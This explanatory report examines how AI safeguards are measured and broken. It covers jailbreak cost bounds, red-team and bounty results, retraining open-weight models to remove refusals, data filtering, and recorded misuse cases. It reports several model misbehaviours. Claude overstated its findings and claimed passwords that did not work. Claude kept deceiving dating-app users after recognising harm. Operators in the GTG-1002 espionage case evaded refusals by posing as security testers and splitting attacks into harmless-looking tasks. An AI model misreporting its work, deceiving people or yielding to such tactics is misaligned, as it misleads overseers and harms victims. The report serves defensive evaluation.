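If 0.3% of possible attacks worked on a service, the chance that 1,000 random attacks would all fail is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A search of that size would therefore be unlikely to find nothing if more than 0.3% of attacks worked. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker choosing attacks at random would need to try about 333 on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues multiply this number by the cost of testing each attack and report that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if there is one, would cost at least $14,200 to find.

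The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, and the test can't show which. It can't rank the two services either, since both have the same bound. Even at a success rate of 0.3%, the pool would contain about 300,000 working attacks, and a lucky attacker might find one on the first try.

The bound also applies only to people who search in this way. An attacker with a method outside the 67 building blocks might spend much less. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, but the AI Security Institute had found one by other means.

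### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists need to break a system's safeguards. The specialists work with the developers, pose as attackers and report what they find so that the developers can fix it. By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. These jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, a comparison FAR.AI didn't make.

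The time they needed varied a great deal:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row is the institute's best-known result, a fortyfold increase in the effort needed to break a model. Part of the increase arose because the specialists broke the older model with a publicly known flaw but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. The row also compares only two models, so it shows how much a developer can improve but not how much developers improved in general. As the last row illustrates, a developer's protection against biological misuse may not indicate how it handles requests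 about hacking.

The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

The institute's specialists have continued to get past safeguards in 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article from May carried by the Indian Express, reports that they got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The chatbot was probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for that model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted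 as an agent.

According to the security company Penligent's summary of what OpenAI published in July about the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch. It developed some of them within hours, with extensive grey-box access. FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol the same month and found nothing. The two results are compatible, because the institute's team had experience, inside information and the chance to revise its attacks. OpenAI may also have fixed the flaws from the last round before FAR.AI started.

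The seven-hour figure from 2025 is for biology and the six-hour figure from 2026 is for hacking, so comparing them doesn't show that progress has stopped. Both are times for people who break safeguards professionally. The institute expects that a novice would have taken far longer to develop the seven-hour attack.

Counting attempts is a third way to measure effort. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful results, or about one for every 29 attempts. That average combines strong and weak models, so it doesn't show how many attempts any one model would withstand.

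### Anthropic's bounty for breaking its classifiers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack a safeguard called "constitutional classifiers". These are separate AI models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. One reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, so it can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples.

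*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty, which offered money to anyone who reported a flaw. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

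Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic, and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Four got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The earlier success doesn't seem to have carried over fully to this more usable version, although the different participants and questions may also have mattered.

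The successor takes less compute to run and refuses fewer requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that it refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The total hours overstate how persistent each attacker was. The 183 people who put in 3,000 hours averaged about 16 hours each, and participants in the public test averaged 11. The lone graduate researcher in Zhang's threat profile, who has one to six months, could put in hundreds of hours and build on every failure. But 183 people will try a wider range of ideas than one person would. NIST sees such competitions as a way to keep tests matched to real adversaries.

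A bounty also attracts only people willing to tell the developer what they found. Someone who expects to make more than $15,000 from a jailbreak has no reason to enter. The rules require one jailbreak to answer every question, but a criminal may need only three of the answers.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was taken out of service because of a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow and non-universal. According to the security company F5, Anthropic complied with US government controls but objected that every deployed model has jailbreaks of this kind. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, and the model returned with a new classifier to detect hacking requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate programming requests.

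The new classifier passes requests it flags to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks after its return, so Opus 4.8 may have handled some of those hacking requests. The test is still a fair test of the service, because customers' requests would be handled the same way, but it may be weaker evidence about Fable 5 itself.

### Whom each test imitates

| Test | Attacker it resembles | Can the attacker revise? | Result |
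| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timm and colleagues, random search | Someone with a good toolkit and no judgement about how to use it | No | Two of four services broken |
| Timm and colleagues, expert-guided | An experienced person who sends the attacks without looking at the replies | No | The same two broken, far more often |
| Cisco's conversations | Someone who keeps talking after a refusal | Yes | Between 8% and 88% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model |
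| Anthropic's first bounty | Many part-time attackers who hope for a prize | Yes | Not broken |
| AI Security Institute | A well-funded professional team, sometimes with inside information | Yes | Every system broken |

The extortion gang isn't in the table. It has an important advantage over FAR.AI's attackers, since it can learn from a refusal, but it is much less capable than the institute's team. A service that fails FAR.AI's test would probably fail against the gang, since gang members could assemble similar attacks from public sources. If only the institute's team broke a service, these tests don't show whether the gang could.

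Other leaderboards cover newer models but measure different things. In August, F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its security index and Grok 4.5 last, in agreement with FAR.AI. A later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third. That may reflect a real improvement by xAI, but the index is a composite score and can't be converted into what an attacker would pay.

The safety company Gray Swan has published a tracker that includes Google's Gemini 4 models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, failing within 15 attacks only 2.3% of the time. This doesn't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because FAR.AI didn't test prompt injection. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained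 pressure.

### Attackers can choose the weakest service

An attacker refused by one service can try another. If several services are good enough for his purpose, his cost is that of breaking the cheapest one, as with alternative branches in Schneier's attack trees. In FAR.AI's estimates for chemical weapons, the cheapest to break is Grok, at $102. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break, the attacker would still pay $102. If xAI fixed every weakness in Grok, he would pay $307 for Gemini. His cost would rise above $14,200 only if xAI and Google both reached the level of the other two companies. Strengthening one service therefore does little to stop this attacker while others remain easy to break.

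In response, FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with the leaderboard. It requires that no known or easily discovered attack of the types tested reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Timm and colleagues say that a developer can meet the standard with publicly described defences that other companies already use, but they don't claim that meeting it makes a service secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of buying AI services, which would give a company a reason to fix weaknesses even if its competitors haven't.

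A developer's safeguards can still matter when other developers' safeguards are weaker, because the best model may be the only one that can do a difficult task. If so, its safeguards determine how much time, money and effort an attacker needs until a less protected model catches up. The AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can give defenders time, for example to fix software flaws before criminals can find them cheaply.

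A draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, builds this comparison into its score for hacking jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what existing tools or models already provide. Help with knocking a website offline scores zero, for example, because attackers can buy that service on the black market or get help from a less protected model. A jailbreak's score can fall when someone releases a less protected competitor, even if the jailbroken service hasn't changed. The forum advises against relying on the scheme until it has revised the draft.

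FAR.AI's prices also leave out the drawbacks of moving between services. An attacker who tries several companies gives each of them a chance to notice him, and he may give up before he finds one with weak safeguards. But each company sees only the requests it receives, so four companies that each log a handful of suspicious questions may all decide there is too little to act on, unless they share what they have seen.

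FAR.AI's random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four services, so biology was the only area where being able to choose among them didn't help the attacker. The lowest cost of such a jailbreak was therefore above $14,200, unless the grader missed a cheaper one.

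## When the adversary has a copy of the model

FAR.AI's prices apply to an attacker who uses somebody else's service. The criminal in the hospital example could instead download a model and run it at home, where the developer's filters and bans would not apply.

An adversary with a copy of the model doesn't need to know how to train away its refusals, because other people have done it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once a skilled person has published such a version, even an unskilled attacker can use it if he can find it and has a computer that can run it. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

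### Which safeguards remain

| Safeguard on a hosted service | What happens once the adversary has the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights until somebody trains it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Gone. A developer can publish a filter with the model, but the adversary can leave it off |
| Logs and monitoring | Gone, because his requests never reach the developer |
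| Identity checks, rate limits and bans | Gone, because he has no account |
| Fixes for new jailbreaks | Reach only people who choose to install the new version |
| Withdrawal of the model | Ends the official download, but existing copies still work |
| Usage policy | Survives as licence terms |
| Gaps in what the model learned | Stay until somebody fills them |

When an adversary has a copy of the model, the developer loses what the AI Security Institute calls access safeguards and maintenance safeguards, along with all the system safeguards outside the weights. Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate what happens when a developer can't withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b,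 an open-weight model that people download from the Hugging Face website more than 3 million times a month.

Licence terms that forbid harmful uses fail the honesty test, as usage policies do. They are also harder to enforce, because the developer of a downloaded model usually won't find out that someone has broken them. Casper and colleagues describe methods for using a model's weights to work out which earlier model it came from. These could help a developer act against a company that openly sells a forbidden variant, but not against an extortion gang that keeps its copy private. Licences probably do influence businesses that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but those businesses are not the adversary considered here.

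### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that a determined attacker won't use the model as released. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured what it could do.

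The gpt-oss study assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Zhang's lone researcher, by comparison, has under $1,000. The study's only limit on its adversary is that they can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible, because anyone who could build one would gain little from the release.

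Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best methods to train versions to be better at biology and at hacking.

They compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an adversary might get by jailbreaking the service.

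| Biology test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Above their score of about 20% | Below | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | Below their 80% | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below their 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
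| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The first row shows why refusal rates mislead. The released gpt-oss scored zero on that test because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than the experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more tests. On those, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

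Retraining improved the model's hacking much less. On professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, the model improved by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws on his own machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a hospital's network probably could not, because each failure might give him away.

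OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the decision to release the model. The first was whether an adversary could retrain it to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an adversary could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI released the model, and Wallace and colleagues accept that this may have added slightly to the biological capability already available.

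The "High" threshold concerns novices, and no novice could have done this retraining. The retraining is still relevant to the threshold because a skilled group could retrain the model and publish the result for novices to download.

Some of the study's errors make gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to other open models, than it was. For example, nobody retrained the other models, so their worst case was probably closer to that of gpt-oss than it appears in the table. Other errors make gpt-oss look less dangerous. The specialist training sets were small, the software tools around the model were simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, so a real adversary with the same budget might have got further. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't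 show that it is safe.

Even so, OpenAI specified an adversary, gave its testers the resources that adversary would have, and published the results. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported that, before release, it retrained the model as an attacker would.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full data and saw no substantial effect from the cut.

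In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more thoroughly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. These models knew much less about topics that stand in for bioweapons knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

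O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small obstacle in absolute terms, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more. The team thinks the data may be harder to get. The material it used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a set of genuinely dangerous documents might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. That would stop a lone researcher with $1,000, though perhaps not a criminal group with $1 million.

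Filtering also did not stop the models from using knowledge supplied by the user, and they performed well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, made the models worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

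The method works on precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it doesn't seem to prevent general tendencies such as abusive language. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the method suits hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Researchers in 2026 have tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. Restoring their largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining as it did for a model that had learned the material and then undergone "unlearning", a treatment meant to erase it. Glarou and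 Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medicine, and at intervals during training they pushed the model away from it. Their model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much retraining as one with filtering alone. But both amounts were tiny, at 2.1 million tokens (roughly the text of 15 to 20 books) against 0.1 million.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in October, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They changed the weights of the published *Deep Ignorance* models in a way that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same but affects how quickly it learns. After a short period of retraining, the filtered model scored 69.3% with this change and 58.5% without it on the questions it was learning from. The unfiltered model scored 68.9%. A change in the opposite direction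 made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from its training data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to retraining.

Their evidence doesn't fully establish that. On questions held back from the retraining, the altered filtered model still trailed, 54% to 60%, although with three runs of each the difference could be chance. They also stopped retraining after about 300 steps, so their result doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. Still, *Deep Ignorance* tested only one form of the weights. An adversary who holds the weights can put them in whichever form learns fastest, and a defence should be judged against that form.

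The question also matters for open models that work directly with genes and proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering their training data has been the usual safeguard. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Nobody had tested how well filtering withstands retraining in such models before they came into use.

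### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model has the same access to it as if the developer had released them for download. Developers decide how well to guard the weights by specifying which attackers they want to stop, and some, such as xAI, don't include governments among them.

A developer may have good reasons for such a limit, because stopping the most capable states could cost more than it can afford. But its analysis of misuse then has to assume that those states can steal the model. Suppose a developer says that its filters keep a state laboratory from getting help with a new weapon, but its security isn't meant to stop that state from stealing the model. The filters then offer no protection against that state, because it can steal the weights and run the model without them.

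The developer may not know that a theft has happened. As a precaution, developers could test closed models the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss, to learn in advance what a thief could do with them. Filtering the training data may also help, because a stolen model would lack whatever knowledge was filtered out, though the thief might be able to add it later.

### Whether one more open model makes a difference

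One argument for publishing a model's weights is that outsiders can then examine it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the best then available. Rosati and colleagues could challenge *Deep Ignorance* only because its models were public. Open weights also spread control over the technology among more people, and they let a bank or a hospital run a model without sending its records to another company.

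Defenders can use the models too. Zhang describes the argument that wide access lets more people audit systems and find flaws, then explains why it may not hold for hacking. Defenders have to cover every way in, and they can't yet rely on AI tools enough to use them in the systems that most need protection. An early poll of experts suggested that attackers may have the advantage, at least for now.

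OpenAI relied partly on a different argument, that a release adds little risk if people can already download something similar. This is sound for any single release if the comparison is fair, but it fails over a series of releases. Suppose models become seriously dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the best open model scores 60. If each new release scores 3 points more than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet the seventh release scores 81. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to judge a model's total risk as well as the increase.

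The models available to an adversary can also change within days. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot AI and the French company Mistral released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Large 4 in the same week of autumn 2026. A developer that withheld a model as too risky might find a week later that withholding it no longer made much difference. Because releasing weights is irreversible, Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its mind.

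The best open models currently trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. On 3 December, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research institute Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that the lag averaged four months between January and May.

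The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Chinese companies make many of the leading open models. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that their lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts their access to chips and American developers make distillation harder.

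These figures give a rough limit on how long a closed service's safeguards can keep a capability from an adversary. If a new closed model is the first that could help the extortion gang break into a hospital, good filters might deny the gang that help for about half a year, until it could download an equally capable model.

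## What recorded cases of misuse show about real adversaries

Developers monitor how people use their services, ban some users, and publish reports on selected cases. The users in these reports wanted something from the model and chose how to get it, so an evaluator can compare them with the attackers described in threat profiles.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model run programs, to break into computer networks. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful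 of the break-ins succeeded.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as starting an attack or deciding what to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore 3% or 4%, well below the 10% to 20% Anthropic gives for the whole campaign, so the percentage depends heavily on what one counts. Claude also exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

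The first obstacle was Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. The operators got past it by saying that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent separately. The operators had a state behind them, but they apparently needed nothing more sophisticated than these two methods, which the extortion gang from the hospital example could also use.

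Monitoring eventually caught the group because its activity was sustained, reaching several operations a second at its peak. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active before it was detected.

Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. A security consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint and added that Anthropic gave no hint of how it had identified the group, despite claiming "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind it. Ars Technica's *Researchers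 question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about the 90% figure.

Beaumont's point about techniques is consistent with Anthropic's own statement that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Anthropic's claim is about how much labour the model saved. The missing evidence is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check who was responsible or how Anthropic arrived at 80% to 90%, a figure that also makes Claude look capable. The account of the false story is easier to believe, because it is embarrassing for Anthropic that such a simple lie worked.

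### Criminals, spies and a hacktivist

Some criminals need no hacking skill to misuse AI. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked it from registering new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The scammers had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and posing as police.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a larger fraud of this kind. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service. No single conversation showed that the studio had promised its customers real people, so Claude lacked the same kind of context as a model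 that writes a phishing email. In a few conversations, Claude recognised in its reasoning that somebody was being harmed, but it stayed in character.

A state group in the same report, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic connects it with Midnight Blizzard, other investigators' name for a group of Russian state hackers. The group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software, and rewrite the software until they didn't. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's tools, and this group found a way to shorten that time. Anthropic says Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, so this case doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's word.

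A French-speaking hacktivist working alone attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. For a month, the hacktivist used stolen API keys, codes that let software use a customer's account. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners.

Other adversaries open accounts in bulk. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude into rival models. It counted 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. That daily peak was close to the total that Anthropic had earlier attributed to Moonshot's whole campaign. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another.

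| Adversary | Safeguard it met | What the safeguard assumed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | Training to refuse | The operators would reveal that the attacks were real | Failed, and monitoring stopped the campaign only after some break-ins |
| Poipet scammers | Bans and a block on new registrations | OpenAI would recognise the same people if they came back | Stopped the accounts that OpenAI knew about |
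| Dating-app studio | Claude's judgement of each conversation | The deception would be visible in the conversation | Failed, and bans came after thousands of people had been deceived |
| GTG-20006 | Investigation and bans | Investigators would find the group before it did much harm | Stopped its use of Claude after it had stolen hundreds of gigabytes |
| Lone hacktivist | The API key | Whoever holds the key is the customer | Only recorded the misuse for a month, under the customers' names |
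| Alibaba | Bans on fraudulent accounts | Replacing the accounts would be difficult | Slowed the campaign briefly |

### How these people compare with the profiles

Some published profiles look realistic beside these cases. Magic's attacker with an undergraduate's skills, for example, resembles two operators of a Chinese espionage campaign whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a school of computer engineering. One of them had been an intern at a security company. Their group targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible, previously unreported flaws in network equipment in one month.

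Budgets are harder to defend as a limit on the attacker, because someone with a stolen key charges the cost to the victim. Google's incident-response company Mandiant handled several such cases in 2026. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in one day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Even $100,000 is about seven times FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. An evaluator should therefore list an attacker's own money and the computing they can use separately in the profile.

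Team size has also become a poor guide to how much work an attacker can do, since the hacktivist handled dozens of targets alone. Anthropic says a campaign like that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an informed guess, because nobody ran the same campaign without a model for comparison. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, describes the change more narrowly in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He says attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

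Incidents in 2026 also led developers to count their own AI agents among the possible adversaries.

### Checking the user instead of the story

GTG-1002's operators only had to type that they were security testers. A developer can instead ask for evidence that is harder to invent.

The simplest form is identity verification. Anthropic can require it when an account shows signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Since the check comes only after a warning sign, an adversary whose account looks ordinary may never face it.

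Under vetted access, which developers often call "trusted access", the developer checks particular people or institutions and gives only them the abilities it considers most dangerous. Everyone else gets a version that refuses requests for those abilities. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

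Anthropic concludes from five cases that, in biology, vetted programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities. In each case, researchers used Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so the classifier let most of this work through, as intended. A stricter classifier would also have blocked people developing painkillers from similar molecules. The user's employer and funding might show which kind of project a request is for when its text doesn't.

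Once users are vetted, the criminal in the hospital example needs convincing documents, a vetted person's login, or someone willing to sell their access in order to pose as a trusted user.

Criminals already have practice at getting past account checks. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 got automated sign-ups past identity checks on other companies' sites, and tricked people into completing genuine checks for him. Thieves have also copied logged-in Claude sessions from infected computers, according to ITmedia's *「パスワードを変えた」「2段階認証も有効にしている」*. With a copied session, they don't need a password or two-factor authentication. The evidence for these thefts is thin, because it comes mainly from one customer's post and Anthropic's emails to affected customers.

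Even a perfect identity check can't establish what someone's work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have passed an identity check and answered every question about their purpose honestly.

#### What honest researchers lose

A researcher who wants vetted access has to prove an affiliation and wait for approval. Anthropic also says it needs to retain some data to recognise misuse and keep access safe, so a company with an unpublished drug has to trust an outsider with its plans. Independent researchers and students will probably find vetting hardest, because they may have no institution to vouch for them. Those who aren't approved have to use a service that refuses some of their legitimate questions.

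Blocking whole countries places a heavier burden on honest researchers. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its regional rules forbid that work as well as dangerous research. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers in its five biology cases meant any harm.

#### Evidence that the controls work

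The most encouraging case is GTG-50020's attempt to reach a Claude model Anthropic had not yet released. He attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and pursued more than a dozen ways in. He stole keys from at least one company, but Anthropic says he never reached the model.

Another case suggests that a control can reduce the help an adversary gets without blocking him completely. A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so he used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judges that they gave him mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, similarly gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model,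 because it considered their safeguards weaker. Like the attackers in FAR.AI's price comparison, Zhipu could choose among services.

Bans worked much less well without a reliable identity check. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in blocked countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days and was using new subscriptions under fresh identities within weeks. The platform also used another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

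Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models during the period it reviewed. That is weak evidence that vetting works, because the public couldn't use Mythos, Fable was out of service for 18 days, and an impostor who passed vetting might have gone unnoticed. A more informative, direct test would have a red team apply to a vetted programme with false credentials and try to buy access from its members. The developer could then report how many attempts succeeded and what they cost.

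### Who gets caught

Developers can only write about the adversaries they find, and careless ones are easier to find. Suppose that 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones misuse a service, and the developer catches half of the careless groups but only 5% of the careful ones. Its records will contain 50 careless groups and 5 careful ones, so careful groups will make up half of the adversaries but only 9% of the recorded cases. A developer that designed its safeguards around those cases would prepare mostly for careless groups.

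OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group that ran a fake think tank in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the group got round OpenAI's block on access from Russia with VPNs, which hide a user's location. Its members then used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors about what they had done. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut "helped get them caught". OpenAI would have had much less to find if they had written the reports in a word processor.

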